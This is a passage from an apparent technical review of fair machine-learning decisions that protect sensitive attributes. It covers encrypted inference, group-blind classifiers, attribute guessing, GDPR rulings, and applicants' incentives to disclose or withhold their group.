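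The greater difficulty is organisational. A second, independent party would have to be available for every decision. Neither party could check whether applicants had stated their group correctly, and some would gain by misstating it. A dishonest lender could also enter an invented score of 0.45 and work out the applicant's group from the result. Stronger protocols can detect a party that breaks the rules of the calculation, but they do not by themselves ensure its inputs are true.

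### Encrypted inference and zero-knowledge proofs

Selecting between precomputed answers works only if the lender can see the applicant's features and run the model itself. If the features must stay hidden too, or if a vendor owns the model and won't share it, the parties need encrypted inference, in which the whole model runs on inputs that its operator cannot read.

For a small model, this need not take much more computation. Kilbertus and colleagues estimate that hiding all of a person's data, not only the sensitive attribute, would double the computation in their three tasks. Large models are harder because they contain many multiplications and many steps that are not simple sums. In 2018, a secure multiplication in the usual floating-point format took more than 15 milliseconds, so a million in sequence would take over four hours. Practical systems therefore use simpler number formats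 and approximate curved functions with straight lines.

Zero-knowledge proofs instead let a company prove a statement about a secret, such as "our model is fair", without revealing anything else about it. A company could prove fairness by proving every prediction on a test dataset and then comparing the groups, but proving predictions is slow. zkLLM, a system from before 2025, needs graphics processors and 15 minutes to prove one prediction by a language model with 13 billion parameters. Another scheme would need an estimated 343,000 seconds (about four days) to prove the fairness of an image classifier with only 62,000 parameters.

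*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on the model's unfairness instead of proving individual predictions. The limit is calculated from the model's weights and from summary statistics about the population, such as the difference between the groups' average incomes. If the groups differ little in income, or the model gives income little weight, income cannot create much unfairness. The summary statistics can come from a census office, so the company may not need anyone's individual attribute for the proof. FairZK produced a proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds.

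This is fast enough to repeat whenever a company updates its model. But the limit applies to the groups' average scores, and acceptance rates can differ even when those averages are equal. More importantly for applicants, FairZK, which hides the company's model from the public, does not hide an applicant's attribute from a company whose rule requires it.

Choosing between two known decisions takes far less computation than running a whole model under encryption or proving that it ran correctly. The computation required is a good reason not to encrypt a large model for every applicant, but it does not justify rejecting a correction that uses the applicant's group while keeping it hidden.

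### What the result still reveals

Jagielski and colleagues also object that secure computation protects the inputs but does not limit what others can infer from the result. They give the example of a support vector machine, a type of model that stores some of its training records. If race is one of the inputs, a company that trains such a model under encryption learns the race of everyone in the stored records when it decrypts the model.

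The objection is even stronger for live decisions, because the lender sees both the score and the decision. As shown earlier, together these reveal which group a person belongs to if their score lies between the two thresholds, and those are the only cases where the lender needed the protocol. With the randomized correction, they reveal which group 167 people belong to. The cryptography still keeps the attribute out of the lender's databases and hides it for most people.

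Published statistics can leak in the same way. The recruitment dashboard in *Co-designing for Compliance* is meant to show how fairness measures change as applications arrive. If it moves from 30 women among 100 applicants to 31 among 101, anyone who knows who applied in between can infer that the new applicant is a woman. The project prefers secure computation to differential privacy because adding noise makes figures from small samples unreliable, so it does not prevent this kind of leak. Updating the dashboard less often makes the attack harder.

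The remedy is to add noise inside the protocol, before anyone sees the result. *PrivFairFL* (Pentyala, Neophytou and colleagues, 2022) does this when choosing a separate threshold for each group in federated learning, where devices jointly train a model while people's data stay on their own devices. Each device splits its owner's group, scores and outcomes among several servers. The servers count the errors in each group at 1,001 possible thresholds, add noise to the counts and publish the resulting error rates. Each server contributes random bits to the noise, so no server knows its value or can subtract it.

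The servers also avoid instructions such as "if this person is in group 1, add one to the count", because running different steps for each group could reveal the group through the program's timing. Instead, they always multiply by the hidden 0 or 1.

The protocol appears to add too little noise to meet its stated privacy guarantee. It sets the noise separately at each of the 1,001 thresholds, although the same people are counted at all of them, so the guarantee for the published results as a whole is much weaker than ε. Adding more noise would fix this but make the results less accurate.

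Even then, the noise would protect only the people whose data determined the thresholds. A new person's device can apply the right threshold without revealing that person's group to a server. This could suit an app that recommends films, but a lender could not rely on it because applicants could choose whichever threshold favoured them.

Noise protects a new applicant from the lender only if it affects the decision about that applicant. The protocol can apply randomized response to the hidden attribute, flipping it with a set probability before selecting the decision. The lender sees only the decision, not the attribute, the randomized value or whether a flip took place.

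This combination has the same accuracy and formal guarantee as asking applicants for noisy reports, but the lender learns less. Noisy reports give the lender evidence about every applicant's group. With the hidden flip at ε = 1, the lender gets equally strong evidence only about the 292 people in the worked example whose decisions change. For the other 1,708, the chance of being in group 1 stays between 44% and 48%.

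The protocol can also draw the flip once for each person and store the result as shares, which gives the same protection as a fixed report without needing a trusted program to make the draw. A dishonest lender could then recover only the flipped attribute, no matter how many invented scores it entered.

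## Fair models that do without the attribute

If a lender's rule is group-blind, its decisions reveal nothing more about an applicant's group to someone who already knows the applicant's features, so the lender does not need noise or cryptography to protect a new applicant's attribute. The difficulty is making the rule fair. In the worked example, a lender that sees only the base classifier's yes or no can equalize the error rates without knowing the group only by holding a lottery. It can do better if it also sees features related to the group.

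### How a group-blind rule corrects a gap

Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, derive the most accurate group-blind rule that keeps a fairness gap within a chosen limit. The rule uses two probabilities for a person with features x:

- η(x), the probability that this person deserves a positive decision
- ρ(x), the probability that this person belongs to group 1.

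Let p be group 1's share of the population. If the criterion is demographic parity and both kinds of error cost the same, the rule accepts everyone for whom

η(x) > ½ + λ · (ρ(x) − p) / (2p(1 − p)).

The number λ is the same for everyone. Without a fairness limit, λ is 0 and the rule accepts anyone who is more likely than not to be deserving. If group 1 then gets too many acceptances, the developer raises λ until the gap is within the limit. This raises the threshold for people whose features suggest they are in group 1 and lowers it for people whose features suggest they are in group 2, with a larger adjustment when the evidence about the group is stronger.

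Suppose the groups are equal in size and λ is 0.1. The threshold is then 0.50 for someone whose features fit both groups equally well, 0.58 for someone who is 90% likely to be in group 1, and 0.42 for someone who is 10% likely to be in group 1. In a group-aware rule, ρ is always 1 or 0, so the same λ gives thresholds of 0.60 and 0.40.

For equal opportunity, the rule uses the probability that a deserving person with features x belongs to group 1, and the adjustment also grows with η(x). In both versions, the developer needs past records that include the attribute to estimate the probabilities and set λ, but a new applicant supplies only the features.

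### A neighbourhood in place of the group

The worked example can show what is lost by doing without the attribute. Suppose everyone lives in the north or the south of a city, with 73.1% of group 1 in the north and 73.1% of group 2 in the south. Within each group, where people live is unrelated to whether they are deserving and to the base classifier's decision.

A person's neighbourhood then works exactly like a noisy report with ε = 1. If the lender treats living in the north as a report of group 1, it can satisfy equalized odds with the same 66.8% accuracy as before. A weaker link between neighbourhood and group would lower the accuracy. If both groups were spread evenly across the city, the lender would have to return to a lottery, with 50% accuracy.

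Nobody has to state their group, and an observer who already knows where a person lives learns nothing more about the person's group from the decision. But an observer who knows only the base and final decisions learns as much about the group as they would with the noisy reports, because every reversal shows that the person lives in the north.

### Why the cost grows

Under Hou and Zhang's formula, weaker evidence about a person's group requires a larger λ to shift the threshold by the same amount. A lender with two equal groups needs λ = 0.1 to raise the threshold by 0.1 for someone who is certainly in group 1, but λ = 0.5 if the features make group 1 only 60% likely. A larger λ moves decisions further from the most accurate ones and magnifies any error in estimating ρ(x).

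A weak link between the features and the group has an advantage, because if the features are independent of the group, every group-blind rule already satisfies demographic parity. Reaching parity reduces accuracy most when the features that predict the outcome also separate the groups, because the lender then has few other features to close the gap with.

Hou and Zhang turn this into bounds on the extra error that comes from having limited data. They measure it against the best fair rule of the same type, group-aware or group-blind. For equal opportunity, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds are

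group-aware: |λ|/√n + e_Y^(1+γ)

group-blind: |λ|/√n + (|λ| · e_A)^(1+γ) + ((1 + |λ|) · e_Y)^(1+γ).

Here n is the number of records used to set λ, and e_Y and e_A are the errors in estimating the probabilities of the outcome and the group. The number γ is larger when fewer people are close to the threshold. In the group-aware case, |λ| never exceeds 1, but in the group-blind case it can grow in proportion to 1/α, where α is the permitted gap. Hou and Zhang also prove that, in the worst case, no other group-blind method can do substantially better.

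They tested the method on simulated data with five features, using 1,000 records to estimate the probabilities, 1,000 to set λ and 5,000 to measure the results. The table shows the average error rate over 100 repetitions, next to the lowest error rate that any fair rule of that type could achieve.

| Permitted gap in true positive rates | Group-blind error | Lowest possible | Group-aware error | Lowest possible |
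|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 25.3% | 21.7% | 17.0% | 15.5% |
| 17 points | 26.7% | 22.3% | 17.1% | 15.6% |
| 14 points | 28.6% | 23.5% | 17.5% | 15.7% |
| 11 points | 29.4% | 24.9% | 18.1% | 16.0% |
| 8 points | 31.2% | 26.3% | 18.3% | 16.1% |

Tightening the limit from 20 points to 8 raised the error by 5.9 percentage points for the group-blind rule and by 1.3 for the group-aware one. The group-blind rule was also much less accurate at the loosest limit. Part of that difference is probably unrelated to fairness, because knowing the group helps predict the outcome in this simulation.

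On the Adult census data, with sex as the attribute, doing without it at prediction time did not visibly increase the error. Both rules had an error of about 15% at every limit from 10 points down to 4. One likely reason is that the Adult records say whether someone is a husband or a wife, so many people's sex can be inferred from the features. Another is that there was little to correct. As the limit was loosened, the gap left by a competing method levelled off at about 9 points, which suggests that an uncorrected model's gap was not much larger.

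The results on the two datasets therefore suggest a problem with the privacy argument. Leaving out the attribute hurts a model's performance least when the other features already reveal it, but that is also when not asking for it gives people the least privacy protection.

The method's formal fairness guarantee holds however the data are distributed, but it relies on a very wide safety margin. For a limit of 10 points, it would require more than 50 million deserving people in each group. The experiments used a much smaller margin. On Adult, with a limit of 4 points, the group-blind rule was supposed to stay within the limit in 95% of runs, but the gap at the 95th percentile was 5.9 points, compared with 6.0 for the group-aware rule. Some of the excess may be measurement noise, because few women in the test records had high incomes.

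### The objection that group-blind rules use group-related traits

Lipton and colleagues object that group-blind rules of this kind still treat groups differently through traits correlated with the group, and that this creates new unfairness between members of the same group.

The neighbourhood rule takes acceptances away from about 52 people in group 2 because they live in the north, although the correction is meant to reduce acceptances in group 1. About 135 accepted people in group 1 cannot lose theirs because they live in the south. Two members of group 1 with the same base decision can have very different chances of being accepted because of where they live, which has nothing to do with what they deserve.

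*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that such rules can create bad incentives. In its example, a group-blind rule achieves demographic parity between men and women by favouring people in fields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over people in male-dominated fields, such as machine learning. A correction intended to help women would then disadvantage women who study machine learning and give other women a reason to avoid the field.

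Lipton and colleagues also show that group-blind rules generally give a worse trade-off between accuracy and equal outcomes than separate thresholds for each group. They conclude that using group membership openly is better.

The objection is convincing against the view that a group-blind rule is neutral because it does not use the attribute. But it does not settle the choice between the two kinds of rule, because it does not account for the privacy risk of asking everyone for their group. Separate thresholds can also amount to direct discrimination.

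A developer can reduce the arbitrariness by excluding features that are irrelevant to the decision, such as the neighbourhood in the worked example. The correction then has to rely on relevant features, such as income. This makes the rule easier to defend but usually less accurate, since the lender has less information about the group.

### Adjusting the weights of a finished model

Most post-processing methods for numerical predictions need each new person's sensitive attribute. Zuo, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Post-processing for Fair Regression via Explainable SVD*, avoid this by changing the model itself. Their criterion is statistical parity, which requires predictions to have the same distribution in both groups.

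The method starts with a trained neural network and records that include the attribute, and has three main steps:

1. Run the records through the network and compare the groups' averages and covariances at one of its last layers. Covariances describe how much the values vary and how they vary together.
2. Change that layer's weights so that its outputs have nearly the same averages and covariances in both groups, while staying close to the original outputs.
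3. Retrain the final layer to recover some accuracy.

The second step uses singular value decomposition, which splits a table of weights into separate directions, each with a numerical strength. Zuo and colleagues first transform the weights so that these strengths limit how far apart the groups can be. The sum of the squared strengths bounds the difference in averages, and a similar calculation with fourth powers bounds the difference in covariances. Shrinking the strengths therefore shrinks the differences, and formulas give the best amount of shrinkage.

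The trained network predicts from the features alone. However, equal averages and covariances guarantee statistical parity only if the layer's inputs are normally distributed in each group. Otherwise, the predictions can still differ between groups.

The next table compares this method with the binning method by Xian and colleagues, which needs each new person's attribute. For this comparison, Zuo and colleagues gave the binning method a separate model's guess of the attribute. The error is the mean squared error, and the gap is the largest difference between the groups in the share of predictions below any given value, so a gap of 0 means statistical parity.

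| Method | Error, law school | Gap, law school | Error, COMPAS | Gap, COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.055 | 0.376 | 0.185 | 0.256 |
| Binning with a guessed attribute | 0.062 | 0.258 | 0.227 | 0.156 |
| Adjusted weights, no attribute | 0.088 | 0.235 | 0.214 | 0.130 |

On COMPAS, adjusting the weights gave a lower error and a smaller gap than binning. On the law school records, where the task was to predict grade averages by race, adjusting the weights raised the error by 60% and still left a large gap. A milder setting had an error of 0.067 and a gap of 0.277, both worse than binning with guesses. Zuo and colleagues describe the law school trade-off as similar to that of the other methods, but guessing looks better on these figures. The figures do not show how well binning would have worked with the true attribute.

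### Averaging over both values of the attribute

Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, propose a simpler method for models that take the attribute as an input. The system asks the model for two predictions, one as if the person were in group 0 and one as if they were in group 1, and uses the average:

new score = ½ · (f(x, 0) + f(x, 1)).

BiasGuard also compares predictions for both values of the sensitive attribute, but it requires the true value as input. CAFP does not, so a new applicant never has to state their group. CAFP makes twice as many predictions but needs no retraining.

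Averaging removes the model's direct use of the attribute but leaves the effect of every feature correlated with it. Arévalo and Oliva prove that CAFP achieves demographic parity if the features are independent of the attribute. Any group-blind rule would do so under that condition, so the proof does not show that CAFP is better than the others. The table gives the demographic parity gap, in percentage points, before and after averaging in their experiments, where the features and the attribute are related.

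| Data and attribute | Logistic regression | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 18.7 → 11.6 | 19.3 → 18.4 | 18.5 → 16.5 |
| COMPAS, race | 23.6 → 16.3 | 18.3 → 13.4 | 18.2 → 14.1 |
| German credit, age | 10.7 → 5.1 | 6.0 → 4.3 | 7.0 → 4.1 |

CAFP changed accuracy by less than 0.7 percentage points in every test. The group-aware equalized-odds correction reduced error-rate gaps much further but lowered accuracy more. For logistic regression on COMPAS, it cut the average difference in error rates from 20.3 points to 0.2, and accuracy fell from 66.6% to 62.0%. CAFP reduced the difference only to 13.1 points, with an accuracy of 66.5%.

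Arévalo and Oliva also claim that the remaining equalized-odds gap is at most half the average change in the model's score when the attribute flips. This cannot be right in general. Suppose the base classifier in the worked example does not take the group as an input. Flipping the group then leaves the score unchanged, so the limit would be zero, yet the true positive rates differ by 20 points. They suggest using the limit to certify that a model meets a fairness requirement, which could lead an organisation to certify an unfair model.

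CAFP is therefore an easy way to stop a model from using the attribute directly. A lender whose model already requires the attribute could use CAFP to stop collecting it, but would still have to measure the remaining gap on real records.

### Guessing the attribute

An organisation can also guess each person's attribute and use the guess in a group-aware rule. The best-known method for race in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), from the research organisation RAND. It combines census figures on surnames and places using Bayes' rule:

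Pr(race | surname, place) ∝ Pr(race | surname) · Pr(place | race).

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group 1 and the rest to group 2, and that members of group 1 are twice as likely as members of group 2 to live in a certain district. If someone with that surname lives in the district, the odds that they belong to group 1 are 0.6 × 2 to 0.4 × 1, or 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75%. This calculation assumes that surname and district are unrelated within each group.

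*Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* (2025) notes that BISG works poorly for people who change their surname after marrying someone of another race. It also describes an earlier experiment in which four types of model guessed a sensitive attribute with 82% to 85% accuracy. Despite their similar accuracy, the models made errors on different people, which was enough to distort measurements of fairness.

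Wrong guesses weaken a correction just as noisy reports do. Suppose the lender's guesses in the worked example are right for 85% of each group and the errors are random. If the lender treats the guesses as true, the gap in true positive rates falls from 20 points to only 8.9. If it knows the error rate, it can close the gap completely, with an accuracy of 68.7%.

That solution depends on the errors being random, which is unlikely with real guesses. If a woman's married name is typical of another group, every lender that uses BISG will guess her group wrong. If people like her also have unusual incomes or repayment rates, the lender's estimate of the error rate will not be enough to make the correction fair.

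The 2025 study tested six fairness methods using guesses of the sensitive attribute that varied in quality. For criminal records and credit card customers, it simulated guesses at 11 levels of accuracy. For 736 politicians on Twitter, it used three existing models that guess gender. With reasonably accurate guesses, the corrected models were fairer than uncorrected models and had similar balanced accuracy. The results varied least with a method that adjusts the features so their distributions match across groups.

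This is evidence that guessing the attribute is better than doing nothing. It is weaker evidence about live decisions, because only two of the six methods needed a guess about each new person, while the other four used guesses only in training. The study also cites advice from research on ranking systems not to use guesses unless they are very accurate.

An organisation may not need to guess anyone's attribute to carry out an audit. In *Beyond Internal Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) consider a bank that knows its customers' savings and occupations, and a census that shows how occupation and ethnicity are related. They calculate the fairness gap for every combined population that fits both sources, which gives a range of possible values. The range contained the true value in all 25,000 simulated cases, but its average was often wrong by 15 percentage points or more. The tests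 involved only three yes-or-no variables, and the method cannot correct an individual decision.

### The privacy cost of a stored guess

A lender that guesses the sensitive attribute doesn't have to ask for it on the application form, but it then holds a guess about everyone, including people who would have refused to answer. With randomized response, ε limits how much a report can reveal, but there is no such limit on a guess, which may be almost certain for someone with a distinctive surname and address.

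Storing a guess of each person's ethnicity beside the lender's decision makes misuse easier, even though anyone with the person's name, address and census tables could make the same guess. A thief could sort the whole file by ethnicity without having to make the guesses first. Wrong guesses also cause a harm that asking people for their ethnicity would avoid, since others may treat those people as members of a group to which they do not belong.

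Group-blind rules can raise the same problem. A lender that applies Hou and Zhang's formula directly has to calculate ρ(x), the probability of group membership, for each applicant. It can delete this number immediately, or train a single model that produces the adjusted score without calculating the probability as a separate step. The reductions method produces models that work this way. A lender that wants to avoid holding guesses about applicants' group membership has to check the system's intermediate results and logs as well as its inputs.

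### Whether a guess is sensitive data under EU law

The GDPR's restrictions on special categories of data also cover data that reveals a sensitive attribute indirectly. The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed this in 2022 in case C-184/20. A Lithuanian law required people who ran publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. These could include the name of a spouse or partner. The court held that publishing the name could indirectly reveal a person's sexual orientation, so it counted as processing a special category of data.

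A partner's name usually leaves little doubt about a person's sensitive attribute, but a guess from a surname and address may be only 75% certain. In C-21/23, a 2024 case about online pharmacy orders, the court treated the orders as health data even if it was only probable that the medicines were for the customers who ordered them.

A lender that records an applicant as "75% likely to belong to group 1" and uses this as the applicant's ethnicity is probably processing a special category of data. It would need an exception, just as if it had asked the applicant for their ethnicity, and the same conditions on correcting bias would apply.

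It is less clear how far this reasoning extends. Surnames and addresses can almost always suggest ethnicity, and treating every customer list as sensitive data would make ordinary business very difficult. A sensible test would depend on whether the organisation draws the inference or makes it easy for others to do so. By that test, a group-blind model that produces only a credit score is more likely to fall outside the restriction than a system that stores guesses about ethnicity, although neither judgment concerned a model of this kind.

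The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate and gives people the right to have errors corrected. A person the lender has placed in the wrong ethnic group could use this right, but would usually have to reveal their true group to do so.

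## Letting people choose whether to disclose

A lender that cannot make a group-blind rule fair enough could let applicants choose whether to disclose the sensitive attribute, and use it only for those who do. This choice means little unless applicants gain something by disclosing and lose nothing by declining.

### What disclosure should give in return

The fair use standard that Suriyakumar and colleagues propose consists of two conditions. Let R_g(h, r) be the error rate of a personalized model h for members of group g who report group r, and let R_g(h₀) be their error rate under a generic model trained without the attribute. For every group g and every other group r, the standard requires

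R_g(h, g) ≤ R_g(h₀)

R_g(h, g) ≤ R_g(h, r).

The first condition compares telling the truth with withholding the attribute, and the second compares telling the truth with claiming another group. If both hold and people want accurate predictions, each group does best on average by telling the truth. A developer can check the conditions by training one extra model.

The sleep apnea model mentioned earlier fails the first condition:

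| Group | Patients | Error without sex and age | Error with sex and age | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% | −11.3 |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% | +2.8 |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% | −1.2 |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% | −0.2 |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% | +2.6 |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% | −2.8 |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% | −1.0 |

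The two groups with more errors contain 15% of the patients. The harm is small in absolute numbers, with about one extra error among the young men and three among the older women. These errors are on the training records, although Suriyakumar and colleagues report that the effects persist on new patients. In their main experiments, which first balanced the outcomes across groups, the same kind of model had an error of 34.2% on new patients, one percentage point higher than the generic model's.

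The losses can arise because the model adds one fixed amount for sex and another for age, so it cannot represent a particular combination of the two. In a constructed example, 25 young men and 25 older women have a disease, while 24 young women and 27 older men do not. A generic model predicts "healthy" for everyone and makes 50 errors. The best personalized model of this kind predicts disease for everyone except older men. It makes 24 errors, all on young women, for whom the generic model was always right.

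Such failures were common in the clinical tasks. With logistic regression and this simple encoding, at least one group was significantly worse off on four of six datasets by error rate, and on five of six by each of two other measures. Some of these results may be false alarms, because the tests used a 10% significance level and covered several groups per dataset. Training a separate model for each group removed every failure on one dataset, but on another it raised the error by 10 points for HIV-positive patients over 30.

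The second condition can fail too. In a model that predicts deaths among patients with acute kidney injury, men whose recorded race was "other" would have had an error rate 5.6 points lower if they had reported a different race.

A clinic may be unable to tell whether a group benefits from disclosing at all. In *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025) derive a lower bound on the chance that a test for this benefit gives the wrong answer. The bound depends on the sizes of the groups, the number of personal attributes and the size of the benefit. Each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups, which leaves fewer people in each. Among the 49 young men in the apnea data, a single patient accounts for two percentage points, so a clinic could not honestly promise them a gain of one percentage point.

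### Participatory systems

Joren, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Participatory Personalization in Classification*, build the choice to disclose into the model. Their "participatory systems" are trees. At the root, a person has reported nothing and receives a generic prediction. At each branch, they can report more information and see how much this would reduce the error for people in their group. Every step along a branch must lower the expected error, and people who stop at the root must do at least as well as under a generic model. Both requirements apply to group averages, so one person's prediction can still get worse.

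To build the tree, the developer trains a pool of models that use different attributes or different parts of the data. An algorithm assigns the most accurate available model to each point in the tree, then removes branches where a statistical test shows no reliable gain. People choose whether to disclose all the attributes or none in the simplest version, and decide on one attribute at a time in the sequential version.

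The next table compares both versions with a model that requires every attribute. The attributes were age and sex, plus race for the heart patients. For the general intensive care patients, they were age and HIV status. The last column shows the average share of attributes the sequential version requested.

| Patients | Error, all attributes required | Error, all-or-nothing choice | Error, sequential choice | Attributes requested |
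|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep apnea | 29.1% | 28.9% | 24.3% | 58% |
| Heart, eICU database | 21.4% | 21.6% | 10.2% | 83% |
| Heart, MIMIC database | 19.4% | 19.2% | 15.7% | 92% |
| Colon cancer | 37.0% | 37.0% | 36.1% | 75% |
| Lung cancer | 19.6% | 19.5% | 18.9% | 58% |
| Intensive care | 20.4% | 20.4% | 11.1% | 75% |

Across the six datasets, the number of groups that lost significantly by disclosing fell from ten to one. But consent contributed little to the improvement in accuracy. The all-or-nothing system changed the error by at most 0.2 points, and nearly all the rest of the improvement came from using several models instead of one. A hospital could get much of that gain while still requiring every attribute.

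No patients took part in these experiments. Joren and colleagues assumed that people would disclose whenever the estimated gain was positive, and left a study with real users to future work.

The guarantee for people who decline rules out the common shortcut of guessing their missing attribute. Guessing defeats the purpose of declining. In the intensive care data, one method of guessing also produced an error of 29.4%, compared with 21.7% for the generic model.

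Even a well-designed tree can reveal what someone chose not to report. In the intensive care system, HIV-positive patients aged 30 or over see an estimated gain of 21.5 points for reporting their age. Those under 30 would gain nothing, so the tree has no branch for them. An HIV-positive patient who withholds their age despite such a large gain is therefore probably under 30.

### Asking each person only for what the decision needs

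Tran and Fioretto (2023), in *Data Minimization at Inference Time*, start from the observation that a few facts may settle a decision whatever the others are. In their example, a lender already knows an applicant's job and computes

score = job − 0.5 · location + 0.5 · income,

where every feature lies between −1 and 1, and approves scores of at least 0. If the job value is 1, the score cannot fall below 0, so the lender can approve without asking anything. If it is −0.9, the score could be anywhere from −1.9 to 0.1. Suppose the applicant then reveals a location of 1. The score cannot exceed −0.9, and the lender can reject without asking about income. With a location of −1, it would have to ask.

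A set of revealed features is a "core feature set" if, given those features, one decision has a probability of at least 1 − δ. The developer chooses δ, the acceptable chance of error. The procedure, MinDRel, works as follows:

1. Check whether the features revealed so far form a core feature set, and stop if they do.
2. Otherwise, estimate the likely values of each missing feature from what is already known.
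3. For each missing feature, calculate how uncertain the decision would remain, on average, after learning it.
4. Ask for the feature that leaves the least uncertainty, and return to the first step.

Entropy measures the uncertainty. It is 0 when the decision is certain and highest when approval and rejection are equally likely. For a linear model like the lender's, the first step is easy when δ = 0, because the highest and lowest possible scores can be calculated directly from the weights.

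On a bank dataset with seven sensitive features, most people had to reveal at most one when δ was above 0. With neural networks and δ = 0, people revealed less than half of their sensitive features, and on some datasets only a tenth, with nearly the same accuracy. Allowing δ up to 0.1 reduced the share to as little as 5%.

Because Tran and Fioretto picked the "sensitive" features at random, these shares measure how redundant the datasets' features are, not how often a lender could avoid asking about race. The second step poses a privacy risk of its own, since the system estimates everything a person has not revealed.

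The idea carries over to the equalized-odds correction. In the worked example, the lender can draw the random number first and ask for the applicant's group only if the draw would reverse the decision for a member of group 1. That happens for 240 of the 900 people the base classifier accepts and 73 of the 1,100 it rejects, so 84% of applicants never have to state their group. For the other 313, the answer determines the decision. Someone in group 1 who is asked has an 80% chance of acceptance if they claim to be in group 2 and a 20% chance if they tell the truth.

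### When honesty costs an acceptance

The designs so far suit patients who want an accurate diagnosis better than loan applicants, who want approval even if the prediction is wrong. Suriyakumar and colleagues call methods that equalize performance across groups "ill-suited for personalization" because they can achieve equality by making predictions worse for the groups they serve best.

The worked example fails both fair use conditions. The correction raises group 1's error from 20% to 30%, and members of group 1 would avoid this increase by claiming to be in group 2, or by withholding their group if the base decision then stood.

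Even if the lender asks everyone, so that being asked reveals nothing, people in group 1 gain on average by lying. Their average chance of acceptance is 40% if they tell the truth and 50% if they claim to be in group 2. Anyone who expects the base classifier to accept them with a probability above 20% does better by claiming group 2, and anyone below 20% does better by claiming group 1. Most people in group 2 therefore have no reason to lie, but those below 20% do.

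Suppose the lender offers the same guarantee as a participatory system, so that the base decision stands for anyone who declines to disclose. If a share t of group 1 still discloses, and these people are typical of their group, the gap in true positive rates is 20 · (1 − t) points. If half of them disclose, the gap is 10 points. The lender could close it only by letting 47% of the disclosers' acceptances stand instead of 73%, which would give more of them a reason to decline.

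The lender could instead penalize applicants who withhold information. In *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2020) study applicants who hide unfavourable facts, such as a bad test score. They call a classifier truthful if hiding a fact never improves the decision for the applicant. If everyone has the information, the decision maker can force disclosure by rejecting anyone who withholds it. But if some people really lack a test score, a truthful classifier that accepts applicants who report only one good score must also accept those who report the same good score and a bad one.

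In the worked example, a truthful rule must treat applicants who decline to disclose their group at least as badly as it would if they gave either answer. It could uphold at most 73% of their acceptances and could reverse none of their rejections. Members of group 2 who kept their group private would therefore lose more than a quarter of their acceptances. The lender cannot both enforce this correction and guarantee that declining does not disadvantage applicants.

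This remedy also works only against withholding information, not against lying. The applicants in that study can hide facts but not invent them, whereas a person can often state a false group on a form. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) notes that existing research on strategic applicants focuses mainly on people who change their features. People can do this under group-blind rules too, and *Unfairness Despite Awareness* (2021) analyses the problem for fair classifiers that do not use group membership at prediction time.

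Some corrections don't penalize truthful disclosure in this way. A lender could equalize true positive rates by accepting some group 2 applicants it would otherwise reject and leaving decisions for group 1 unchanged, though more borrowers would default. Members of group 2 would then want to disclose their group, but members of group 1 would have a reason to pose as members of group 2. If the lender demanded proof, not disclosing would suggest that an applicant belonged to group 1.

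### What a refusal reveals

Declining to disclose an attribute is itself evidence about it whenever one group declines more often than another. If two groups are equal in size, and 60% of group 1 and 10% of group 2 decline, a person who declines has an 86% chance of being in group 1. A noisy report with ε = 1 would be weaker evidence, giving a 73% chance.

*I Prefer Not To Say* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2022) shows how a model can use this evidence against people. In its example, a health insurer invites customers to share data from a fitness app. If fit people share more often, a model trained on the results learns to predict higher costs for customers who decline.

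In their experiments, ordinary models gave people who withheld a feature fewer favourable predictions than a model that never used the feature. On the COMPAS criminal records, where the optional feature was the number of prior offences, the share was 32.9% instead of 51.2%. On diabetes data, where it was a glucose measurement, the share was 45.2% instead of 60.3%. But the refusals were simulated, and the chance of withholding a value depended on the value. The only two datasets with real gaps described a water treatment plant and horses with colic. The experiments therefore show that models can penalise people for withholding a feature, but they don't measure how large the penalty would be for real applicants.

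The proposed remedy is Protected User Consent. For someone who declines to share optional data, the model must predict the average outcome among everyone with the same basic features, whether or not they shared it. To achieve this, the developer copies each record that contains the optional data, deletes that data from the copy, and adds the copy to the training data. Suppose three customers of an insurer have the same basic features. Two shared their fitness data and cost the insurer $3,000 and $5,000, and the third declined and cost $64,000. An ordinary model would predict $64,000 for the next such customer who declines, while the protected model would predict $24,000, the average of all three.

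This protection reduced accuracy somewhat. When people withheld data strategically, the error on COMPAS was 40.9%, compared with 36.7% for an ordinary model and 42.9% for one that never used the optional feature. Leemann and colleagues also prove that, if an insurer must offer the basic price to everyone who declines to share data, the protected model remains the most accurate even when customers share only data that lowers their premium. That works for a discount for fit customers, but not for a fairness correction that needs some people to disclose data against their own interest.

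The remedy also limits only how the model uses a refusal. The lender's files still record the refusal, so an employee or a thief can draw the same inference from them. A lender that already uses secure computation could hide the refusal by treating "declined" as a third secret value alongside the two groups and having the protocol select among three possible decisions.

### How willing people are to disclose

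He, Jahangirirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data*, surveyed job seekers in Europe and analysed 795 responses. Participants considered sharing sensitive data after a hiring process had ended, so that an auditor could check the process for bias. They rated each feature of the arrangement on a scale that runs from 0 for least acceptable to 100 for most acceptable:

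| Feature of the arrangement | Average acceptance |
|---|---|
| No payment | 40 |
| $5 gift card | 80 |
| Anonymization and encryption | 76 |
| The same, with the data split between parties | 86 |
| A regulator or auditor collects the data | 74 |
| The company that develops the hiring system collects the data | 64 |

When people ranked the features of an arrangement directly, they put privacy protection first and payment last, but payment had the most influence when they chose between complete arrangements. A lender might therefore get more people to disclose by paying them, but it would be harder to say that they consented freely.

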